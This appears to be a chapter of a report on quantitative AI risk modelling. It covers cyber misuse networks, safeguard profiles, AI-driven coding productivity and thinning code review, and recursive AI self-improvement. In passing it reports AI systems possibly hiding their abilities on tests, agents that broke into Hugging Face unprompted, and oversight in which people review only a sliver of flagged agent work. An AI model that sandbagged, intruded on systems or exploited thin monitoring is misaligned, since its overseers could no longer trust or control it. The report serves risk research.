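A trial can measure how much an AI system helps one group of people with one task. The resulting damage also depends on how many people attempt it, how often they try, how good their targets' defences are, and how much harm each success does. A quantitative risk model combines all of these. Cyber crime is a convenient place to start because attacks are common enough to leave records and much of the harm is financial.

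Two papers from December 2025 present such a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, led both projects. Its researchers object to the usual practice of testing for a dangerous capability and adding safeguards if the result crosses a threshold, because this doesn't show how large the risk was or how much the safeguards reduced it. They add that separate thresholds miss dangerous combinations of capabilities and affordances.

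### The six steps

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into risk factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage a successful attack does.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline.
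4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that provide indirect evidence about the factors. In practice these are benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would have if attackers used an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, including the experts' uncertainty, into a range for the total damage.

The researchers' lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, of which they kept nine. They favoured attacks that are already common and attacks they expected AI to help with. The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending deceptive emails to a state's intelligence service stealing secrets. They include two pairs in which only the size of the target differs, to see whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets. The researchers based the stages of each attack on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers'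 actions into 14 categories.

The baselines rely mostly on statistics from the previous two or three years, and a cyber security expert reviewed each one. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

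The indicators were two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities that a model has to find, exploit or repair. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty so they could describe a system by the hardest task it can solve. They then asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given stage if it had full access to an AI that could reliably solve a particular task but none harder.

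One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, has ten factors, and the researchers asked about five levels of difficulty. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and made all the estimates again. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

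Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight by role-playing five security specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

### What a Bayesian network does

Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of values that its direct influences can take.

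In a small invented network, some criminal groups use a strong AI system and the rest use a weak one. The system a group uses affects two stages of an attack.

| AI system | Share of attempts | Chance of getting in | Chance of spreading, once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Weak | 70% | 20% | 50% |

To find how often both stages succeed, multiply along each row and add the results:

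0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.096 + 0.070 = 16.6%.

Averaging each stage over all attempts before multiplying would give 26% and 59%, whose product is only 15.3%. That is too low because the same groups tend to do well at both stages. The network avoids this error by including the AI system as a common cause of success at both stages.

Analysts can also use a network to infer causes from effects. Of all attempts, 26% succeed, and 12% both succeed and come from groups with a strong system (0.3 × 0.4). A victim who discovers a break-in can therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the attacker has a strong system from 30% to 12/26, or 46%.

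In the cyber models, arrows lead from the benchmark score, the common cause, to the factors. Each stage also depends on success at the one before. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, with chances of 20% and 10%, the network combines them as 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The researchers use their networks only to estimate damage from scores. They left out too many links to use the networks for other questions, such as what success at one stage implies about success at another.

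### Small increases that multiply

Suppose criminal groups attack small medical practices, including clinics like the one with the AI assistant. Expected damage in a year is

number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success,

where the chance of success is the product of the chances at three stages. All the figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
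|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group | 20 | 26 | 1.3 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 26% | 1.3 |
| Chance of spreading | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of completing the attack | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected annual damage | $20.0 million | $58.9 million | 2.94 |

No factor rises by more than 30%, but the damage almost triples. An evaluator who looked at each factor separately might call every change modest.

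If the separate effects of the increases added up, the damage would rise by 120%, to $44 million. The other $14.9 million is an interaction on the additive scale. There is no interaction on the multiplicative scale, because the model assumes that the factors multiply. A risk model of this kind can therefore be used to work out what follows if the factors combine in a certain way, but checking whether they do requires tests of the combination, like those with pairs of agent skills.

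When one stage is a bottleneck, the same structure limits how much AI can raise the overall success rate by improving the other stages. Suppose an attack on a well-defended hospital has three stages with success rates of 80%, 5% and 80%, so that 3.2% of attempts succeed. AI that raises the first and last rates to 100% raises the overall rate only to 5%, a multiplier of 1.56. Doubling the middle rate to 10% doubles the overall rate, even without any help at the other stages. A high score on a benchmark of skill at the easy stages therefore means little for this target, and the hospital should spend its money on defending the middle stage.

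Multipliers can also be used to calculate each factor's share of an increase. A factor's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier. In the example, the three stages together multiply success by 1.72, so they account for half the increase (log 1.72 / log 2.94 = 0.50). Attempts account for 24%, the number of groups 17%, and damage per success 9%. Murray and colleagues used this method to find which factors matter most in their scenarios.

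### From single numbers to a range

The experts gave ranges, so the researchers multiplied them using Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces a difficult calculation with many random draws. In each round, the computer picks an expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual damage. If 900 of 1,000 rounds give more than $1 billion, the risk model gives 90% confidence that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

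That confidence is about the average year. The simulation does not represent the difference between quiet years and disastrous ones, so it can't give the probability of a single catastrophic year. Murray and colleagues think this probably leads them to underestimate risks in which rare, very large losses account for much of the total. They recommend modelling such losses separately.

The width of a range also affects its average. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is

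(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline for damage per attack has a most likely value of $1 million, a minimum of $0.5 million and a maximum of $10 million. Its mean is $2.4 million. If an estimator then says that AI raises the most likely value to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $2 million, the mean falls to $1.3 million. The estimator expects more damage in a typical attack, yet the calculated risk has gone down.

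### Results for nine scenarios

This seems to have happened in the cyber study. At the capabilities of the best AI systems in October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and fell below it in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases to Claude often arguing that the AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers, and to its tendency to give narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline. The hindrance to skilled attackers could be a real effect, but the difference in ranges comes from the way the estimates were made, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI reduces these risks.

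Estimated risk increased most for amateur phishing. Claude's explanation was that AI can already gather information about targets and write personalised emails. The estimated risk rose again when the researchers assumed a system that could solve every benchmark task. Attacks on large infrastructure show how removing a bottleneck can produce such a rise. Claude estimated that existing AI could give little help with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve every task could probably help with them.

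None of the four main factors explained most of the change across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts increase the risk of getting caught. The paper's summary highlights three attack stages, Initial Access, Execution and Impact, and its detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. These stages contributed a lot in some scenarios, but little or negatively in others.

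The factors sometimes moved in opposite directions. For data breaches, the estimated chance of success did not improve with 2025 systems, but the number of attacks and the total damage both rose sharply. A test of whether AI makes each attack better would have missed this increase.

There was no clear sign that AI helps ransomware groups move from small companies to large ones. The estimated number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For infrastructure, AI attracted more attackers to large facilities, but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones.

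These results reflect the estimators' opinions, mostly those of one language model. They also use benchmark scores from a year ago, when the best systems solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### How people and the language model compared

Both the nine experts and Claude made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. Claude's probability estimates differed from the experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

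Disagreements about individual quantities multiply, just as increases do. If one estimator's figures were 70% lower than another's for each of three quantities, its total would be 0.3³ = 0.027 of the other's, or about 1/37. The experts' estimates implied a much greater increase in risk than Claude's, in places by more than a factor of ten. If the experts are right, the eight scenarios that rely on Claude's estimates may greatly understate the danger. But nobody knows whose estimates are closer to the truth, and a small number of very high values pulled the experts' average above the middle half of their simulated results.

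The experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should presumably be less certain of it. The correlation between how far an expert's estimate was from the group's and how wide the expert's range was averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

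Claude sometimes made a different mistake, estimating a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that this AI could solve all the easier ones too. The researchers suggest that Claude may have paid more attention to how relevant each task was to the attack. The human experts gave estimates that rose more steadily, but they saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to write down rising numbers.

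Across the nine scenarios, uncertainty about the total almost always grew with AI capability. No single factor explained most of that uncertainty, so most of it would remain even with better evidence about one factor, such as the number of attackers.

### The link from a score to an attack

The step from benchmark scores to risk factors has the least evidence behind it. There is no data on how many more criminals take up ransomware when an AI solves a harder Cybench task, so the experts had to guess. The scenario with the largest increase involves phishing, which depends on persuading people. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so this scenario has one of the least relevant indicators. Expert forecasts of uplift can also be badly wrong, as they were for the laboratory trial of novices.

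To check whether Claude's estimates were consistent, Murray and colleagues gave it comparable results from the two benchmarks, and its estimates of uplift differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. But they acknowledge that agreement between two methods doesn't rule out an error in both.

The scores may also be too low, either because an AI system hides its ability or because testers don't try hard enough to draw it out. Every factor that depends on the score would then be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility in the network would affect the result more than any other parameter does.

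They defend expert estimates on the grounds that the alternatives are limited. Uplift trials would give better evidence, but nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage or test an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Nuclear safety engineers also rely on expert judgement where they lack data. These are good reasons to ask experts, but they don't make their estimates more accurate.

### Attacks missing from the list

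A risk model covers only the scenarios its makers include. Murray and colleagues say their selection favours kinds of attack that have happened before, and that experts had suggested new ones, such as attacks carried out by AI agents themselves. Murray and colleagues thought this bias might be justified for the next 12 months because novel attacks would probably be a small part of the risk. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. A model that starts by counting human attackers leaves out such incidents, though one incident doesn't prove that they account for much of the total damage.

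*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts more effort into finding scenarios. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to identify sequences of events that could end in an accident and to estimate how likely and severe they are. Engineers can often work from the known failure rates of parts such as generators and transformers. An AI system doesn't divide into parts like these, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered.

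Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, and of the areas of life it could affect. Assessors then trace the pathways between capabilities and harms in both directions. Working forward, they might start with an assistant's ability to read messages and ask what a hostile message could make it do. Working backward, they might start with the disclosure of patients' records and ask which tools, permissions and mistakes could lead to it. The backward search can find pathways that the forward search missed.

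Their method also includes two exercises for examining dependencies. In one, assessors imagine a single feature at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and identify which new harms become possible. In the other, they consider pairs of features and ask whether each combination creates a new pathway, strengthens an existing one, or changes its nature. They consider only some larger combinations.

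This breadth makes the method less precise. Assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. In the medical-practice example, the damage almost tripled after AI, but a band from $10 million to $100 million would contain both figures. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this imprecision because they consider a rough answer to the right question more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues worry that the method produces an overwhelming number of scenarios. Assessors could use the two approaches in sequence, starting with the broad search to decide which pathways to model in detail.

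### Errors that go the same way

Even with the right scenarios, the accuracy of the total depends on whether the errors in the factors are independent. Suppose each of the four main factors is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of four. If they all go in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 16.

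The simulation allows for some of this by taking all the values in a round from the same expert, so someone who is pessimistic about every factor stays pessimistic throughout. But it leaves out other connections. Murray and colleagues point out that an attack that succeeds more often should attract more attackers, which their model does not measure. In the medical-practice example, the extra groups might arrive because the chance of success had risen. An expert who estimated the number of groups without considering this would set it too low.

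### Defenders and safeguards

The cyber models keep defences fixed while attackers improve, so the published results are best read as the effect of AI on attackers alone. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and note that the models could include better defences later. In the medical-practice example, if AI helped defenders halve the attackers' chance of getting in, the damage would fall from $58.9 million to $29.4 million, which is still above the baseline without AI. If it also halved the chance of spreading, the damage would fall to $14.7 million, which is below the baseline.

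They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, either because they got past its safeguards or because they use a modified open model. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could include the probability of that access. The probability would apply only to the extra damage that AI causes, because criminals can still attack without it. With a 50% chance of access, expected damage in the example would be $20 million plus half of the extra $38.9 million, or $39.4 million.

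*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures safeguards as one of three stages on the way to misuse. It tests 12 commercial models, mainly on chemistry and biology. The first stage is the hazardous knowledge a model shows in multiple-choice questions. The second is how well it resists five rounds of pressure from an automated attacker. The third combines how often it answers harmful queries with how usable those answers are.

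A model's score at one stage was a poor predictor of its scores at the others, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.56 across models. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but scored 89.9 and 60.2 out of 100 for resisting pressure. In a small cyber test of three older models, all answered nearly every knowledge question correctly, but their resistance scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

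For this reason, Jin and colleagues report a profile instead of a single score. They do calculate one composite, the share of harmful queries a model answers multiplied by the average severity of its answers, but it can hide important differences:

| Model | Queries answered | Average severity (0–100) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |

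The two models' composites are nearly equal, although one model answers every query and the other refuses or drops some but gives more usable answers to the rest. Jin and colleagues warn that the composite is in points per query, not a probability of real-world harm. The points aren't an absolute measure of severity either, since three human experts scored a sample of the answers 18.4 points lower, on average, than the language model that graded them.

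The composite also depends on how empty replies are scored. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest composite, 58.3, but 19.5% of the harmful queries got an empty reply, apparently because a filter outside the model blocked the answer. If those queries are counted as answered with the model's usual severity, its composite rises to 73.0, which is the more suitable figure for estimating what would happen without the filter. The lower figure is more suitable for judging the service as sold.

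Profiles like these could help estimate the access factor missing from the cyber models, but a refusal rate can't simply be used as that factor. If a system refuses 90% of the time and tries are independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. Damage also depends on how many people would misuse the answer and what they would manage to do with it, which Jin and colleagues' profile doesn't cover.

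### Checking an explicit assumption

The modellers' main reply to all these objections is that explicit numbers can be checked. Almost any outcome is compatible with a company's claim that AI "significantly" increases cyber risk. But if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, Murray and colleagues would treat that as strong evidence against the model and review its assumptions.

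Numbers also help people find out why they disagree. Two experts who expect damage of $30 million and $59 million can compare their estimates factor by factor. If they disagree only about the chance that an attacker gets in, they can look for evidence on that. Murray and colleagues see this as a reason to publish uncertain figures. It is a good reason as long as readers don't treat the total as a forecast before anyone has checked the factors.

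Total damage is hard to check because victims often hide attacks and different sources give very different figures for the same statistic. A tenfold increase would probably still show up in the data, but a 30% rise might not. AI systems, criminals and defences also change at the same time, so even a clear change in damage could have several causes.

One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each group will carry out many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals both lock a victim's files and steal copies. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. But criminals may change their methods for other reasons. Clop, a ransomware group once known for double extortion, increasingly steals data without locking files. If other groups do the same, the number of double-extortion attacks could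 fall even while AI makes the groups more effective.

Controlled trials would avoid some of these problems. The researchers plan to use their models to predict the results of cyber uplift studies and to register the predictions before the studies begin. A trial comparing people working with and without AI could test an individual estimate, such as the chance of completing one stage of an attack, without depending on crime statistics. Researchers would still have to check the number of attackers and the damage per attack against events outside the laboratory.

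## From faster coding to finished software, and back to AI development

Software development leaves much better records than cyber crime does. Companies log every change to their code, and some also log when their programmers use AI. With these records, researchers can follow one capability, programming, from test scores to finished products. Some of those products are new AI models, so better programming can also help improve AI capabilities.

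### Coding scores and economic effects

Tests that were meant to stay hard for AI models for years now saturate within months, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anthropic gives the example of a test in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

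That doesn't mean research became five times as fast. The score is the share of selected tasks that a system solves. It doesn't measure how often such tasks come up, how much of the job they make up, or how long a person needs to check the result. Anthropic likewise argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies.

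### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The official measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

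The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed over that period, so He et al. estimated AI's effect using staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on developers having started to use AI at different times. The method compares each developer's output before and after starting, then divides out the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed constant. If a new user's output rises by a factor of 1.8 while the colleagues' rises by a factor of 1.2, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.8/1.2 = 1.5.

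The main estimate was a factor of 1.46 at the level of AI use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The method assumes that new users would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat before they started, which supports this assumption, but some may have made other changes to how they worked at the same time.

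The size of the effect is also uncertain. Estimates of the average effect over all the months after adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest are not significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those two are too low because the methods behind them count the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as an effect of the calendar instead of AI.

A target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These results are good evidence that developers weren't simply gaming the measure, but they don't show that the extra code was worth having. Longer pull requests may also partly reflect wordier code.

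### What happened to code review

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
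| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total also tripled, roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review (3.1 × 32% / 11%). The number with written human comments still rose by about two thirds, so reviewers were doing more work than before but covering a smaller share of the code.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A high merge rate is also weaker evidence of quality once review has become more lenient.

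Other data suggest that the pressure on reviewers is common. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the software analytics company Faros AI found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91%. Faros AI has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for measuring this kind of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

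Some companies have chosen to do without human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Human review takes time but is also a safeguard, so faster coding can pressure a company to weaken a protection it had when it judged the tool safe.

### From lines of code to apps that people use

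In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect further with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

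| Measure | Multiple of the expected level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage, from a 180% rise in commits to a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four.

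Comparing developers with others from a year earlier counts any general growth in GitHub activity over that year as an effect of AI. Demirer and colleagues checked for this kind of error by applying the method to coding tools without AI. The shrinking pattern is also harder to dismiss than the size of any one effect, because every row of the table uses the same developers and comparison group.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

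Suppose a company that makes booking software for clinics needs ten weeks for each release. Coding takes four weeks. Planning, review, testing and approval take the other six. If AI makes coding three times faster, the four weeks become 1.33 and the release takes 7.33 weeks. Coding time has fallen by 67%, but total time has fallen by only 27%:

time saved = p(1 − 1/s) = 0.4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.27,

where p is coding's share of the time and s is how many times faster it becomes. Even instant coding would save only 40%. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

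The saving shrinks further if faster coding makes another stage slower. Suppose review normally takes two of the six remaining weeks, but now takes four because there is more code to read. The release then takes 9.33 weeks, a saving of 7%. If reviewers work in parallel with the programmers and were already fully occupied, the extra code only lengthens their queue.

Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of human effort. Its main parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. With invented equal weights for code, X, and human effort, H, one stage of the model would be

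output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding even more code has almost no further effect. With several such stages in a row, a huge increase in code can become a small increase in releases.

### Other reasons for the gap

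The pattern is consistent with a human bottleneck, but it could have other causes. Much of the extra output may have little value. AI makes it easy to try an idea, so developers may start projects they never intend to release. A growing share of new apps in the app stores fail to reach even a modest audience, but Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

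Delay could also explain the gap. In He and colleagues' company, the effect reached a doubling only after nine months of use, by a less strict estimate than the main one, and releases come later than commits. If delay is the main cause, releases should catch up as users gain experience, even if review stays slow. With a review bottleneck, the gap would last until companies added reviewers, automated the review or stopped doing it.

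Some of the gap may also come from measurement. The app stores exclude software that companies build for themselves, and many websites change daily without a numbered release. A release today might contain more improvements than one did in 2024. But broader surveys don't suggest a large hidden gain. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

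As with uplift in the laboratory, the gain also depends on the user and the task. In He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI made them 19% slower.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies are software companies, and if AI speeds up their research, the next model may arrive sooner and speed up research further. People call this recursive self-improvement, although some use the term only once AI builds its successor without human help.

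In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction, or above. No measured area had reached level 5.

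The 26% figure is an indirect estimate. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists.

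Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work wouldn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also saves time on work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but does not yet believe AI has doubled its speed.

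*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two larger figures from Anthropic. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Together with the overall gain of less than a factor of two, these figures resemble the pattern on GitHub, where the gain was largest in code and smallest in the final result. The periods and methods differ, so the resemblance is only suggestive. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic too.

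The same problem affects oversight of the agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for further review, and people look at about 50 of the most urgent.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

A feedback loop can exist without causing runaway growth. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their answer depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given capability. Suppose efficiency starts at 100 and rises by 10 in a year, or 10%. The table shows three possible outcomes when efficiency later reaches 200.

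| Yearly improvement at 200 | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9% | Growth slows down |
| 20 | 10% | Growth stays steady |
| 25 | 12.5% | Growth speeds up |

Efficiency has doubled, so the yearly improvement has to more than double for growth to accelerate. In terms of small changes, 1% more efficiency must raise the rate of improvement by more than 1%. It can do this in two ways, which gives the condition

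a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of improvement caused directly by 1% more efficiency. It captures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The percentage increase in AI capability from 1% more efficiency is c, and the percentage increase in the rate of improvement from 1% more capability is b. The product b × c is the feedback through AI itself.

To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The researchers also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so efficiency has grown as fast as effort. On these assumptions, the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort,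 an increase of about 15% per point.

The estimate for recent models is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. If engineers have since become four times as productive, the gain per point is

ln(4)/16 = 0.087,

or about 9%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, they would have had to become almost 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

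### How much the calculation can bear

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It comes from employees' own estimates, and research also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase just because engineers become more productive. Anthropic's judgement that research is less than twice as fast covers the whole process, so it is arguably a better input for the formula. It would imply a gain of at most about 4% per point, well below the threshold.

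Two other uncertainties could instead put the gain per point above the 15% threshold. First, the 9% estimate is an average over 16 points, and the later points may have helped more. If the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each would have been worth about 17% on the same logarithmic measure. Second, the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of three a year but list another estimate of ten. With a factor of ten and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

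The result is therefore a reasonable central guess, but it doesn't show that acceleration is far off. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay there. One worry is that AI agents find only the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) illustrate this in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* by comparing an agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Bottlenecks inside training could also end a spurt. If two processes each account for half of a model's training cost and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost cannot fall by more than half. Experiments may be another bottleneck, since by one estimate about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather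 than final training runs.

The feedback loop in AI development could also accelerate without much effect on the wider economy. It needs only the capabilities that help with AI research, such as optimising code when a program can measure its speed. Scores on those tasks could rise quickly while releases, app use and company productivity barely changed. Slow progress in the wider economy is therefore weak evidence that AI research isn't speeding up.

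### Data that would connect capability to impact

Even He and colleagues' detailed records can't show how much a more capable model adds. The usage logs don't record which model each developer used, and AI use was already rising at the time of every major release. When the researchers tested for the effect of a fictitious release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

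Logs that recorded the model behind each task would help, though people would still choose when to switch. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of extra capability for this reason. A company could run one fairly easily by giving a new model to a random half of its teams a few weeks early, since companies often release tools in stages anyway. If the new model scored four index points higher than the old one and the teams using it completed 20% more research than the others, the gain would be ln(1.2)/4, or about 5% per point.

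Researchers can't learn how the effect depends on review rules, budget or training by studying one company, because these are the same for all its developers. They need a panel, which measures many firms repeatedly. It should follow the same work from commits to releases and use, and record faults that appear months later. Researchers could then see whether firms that expand their review capacity get more finished software from the same tools, as the bottleneck explanation predicts.

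Almost all the data on AI research itself come from the companies. An OpenAI chart, described by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. The chart measures use, and heavy use is compatible with a small gain. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are self-reported, and the companies have mixed incentives because a fast pace may attract investors but worry regulators. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics. The evaluators could start by having people rate a random sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

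## Harms that accumulate across society

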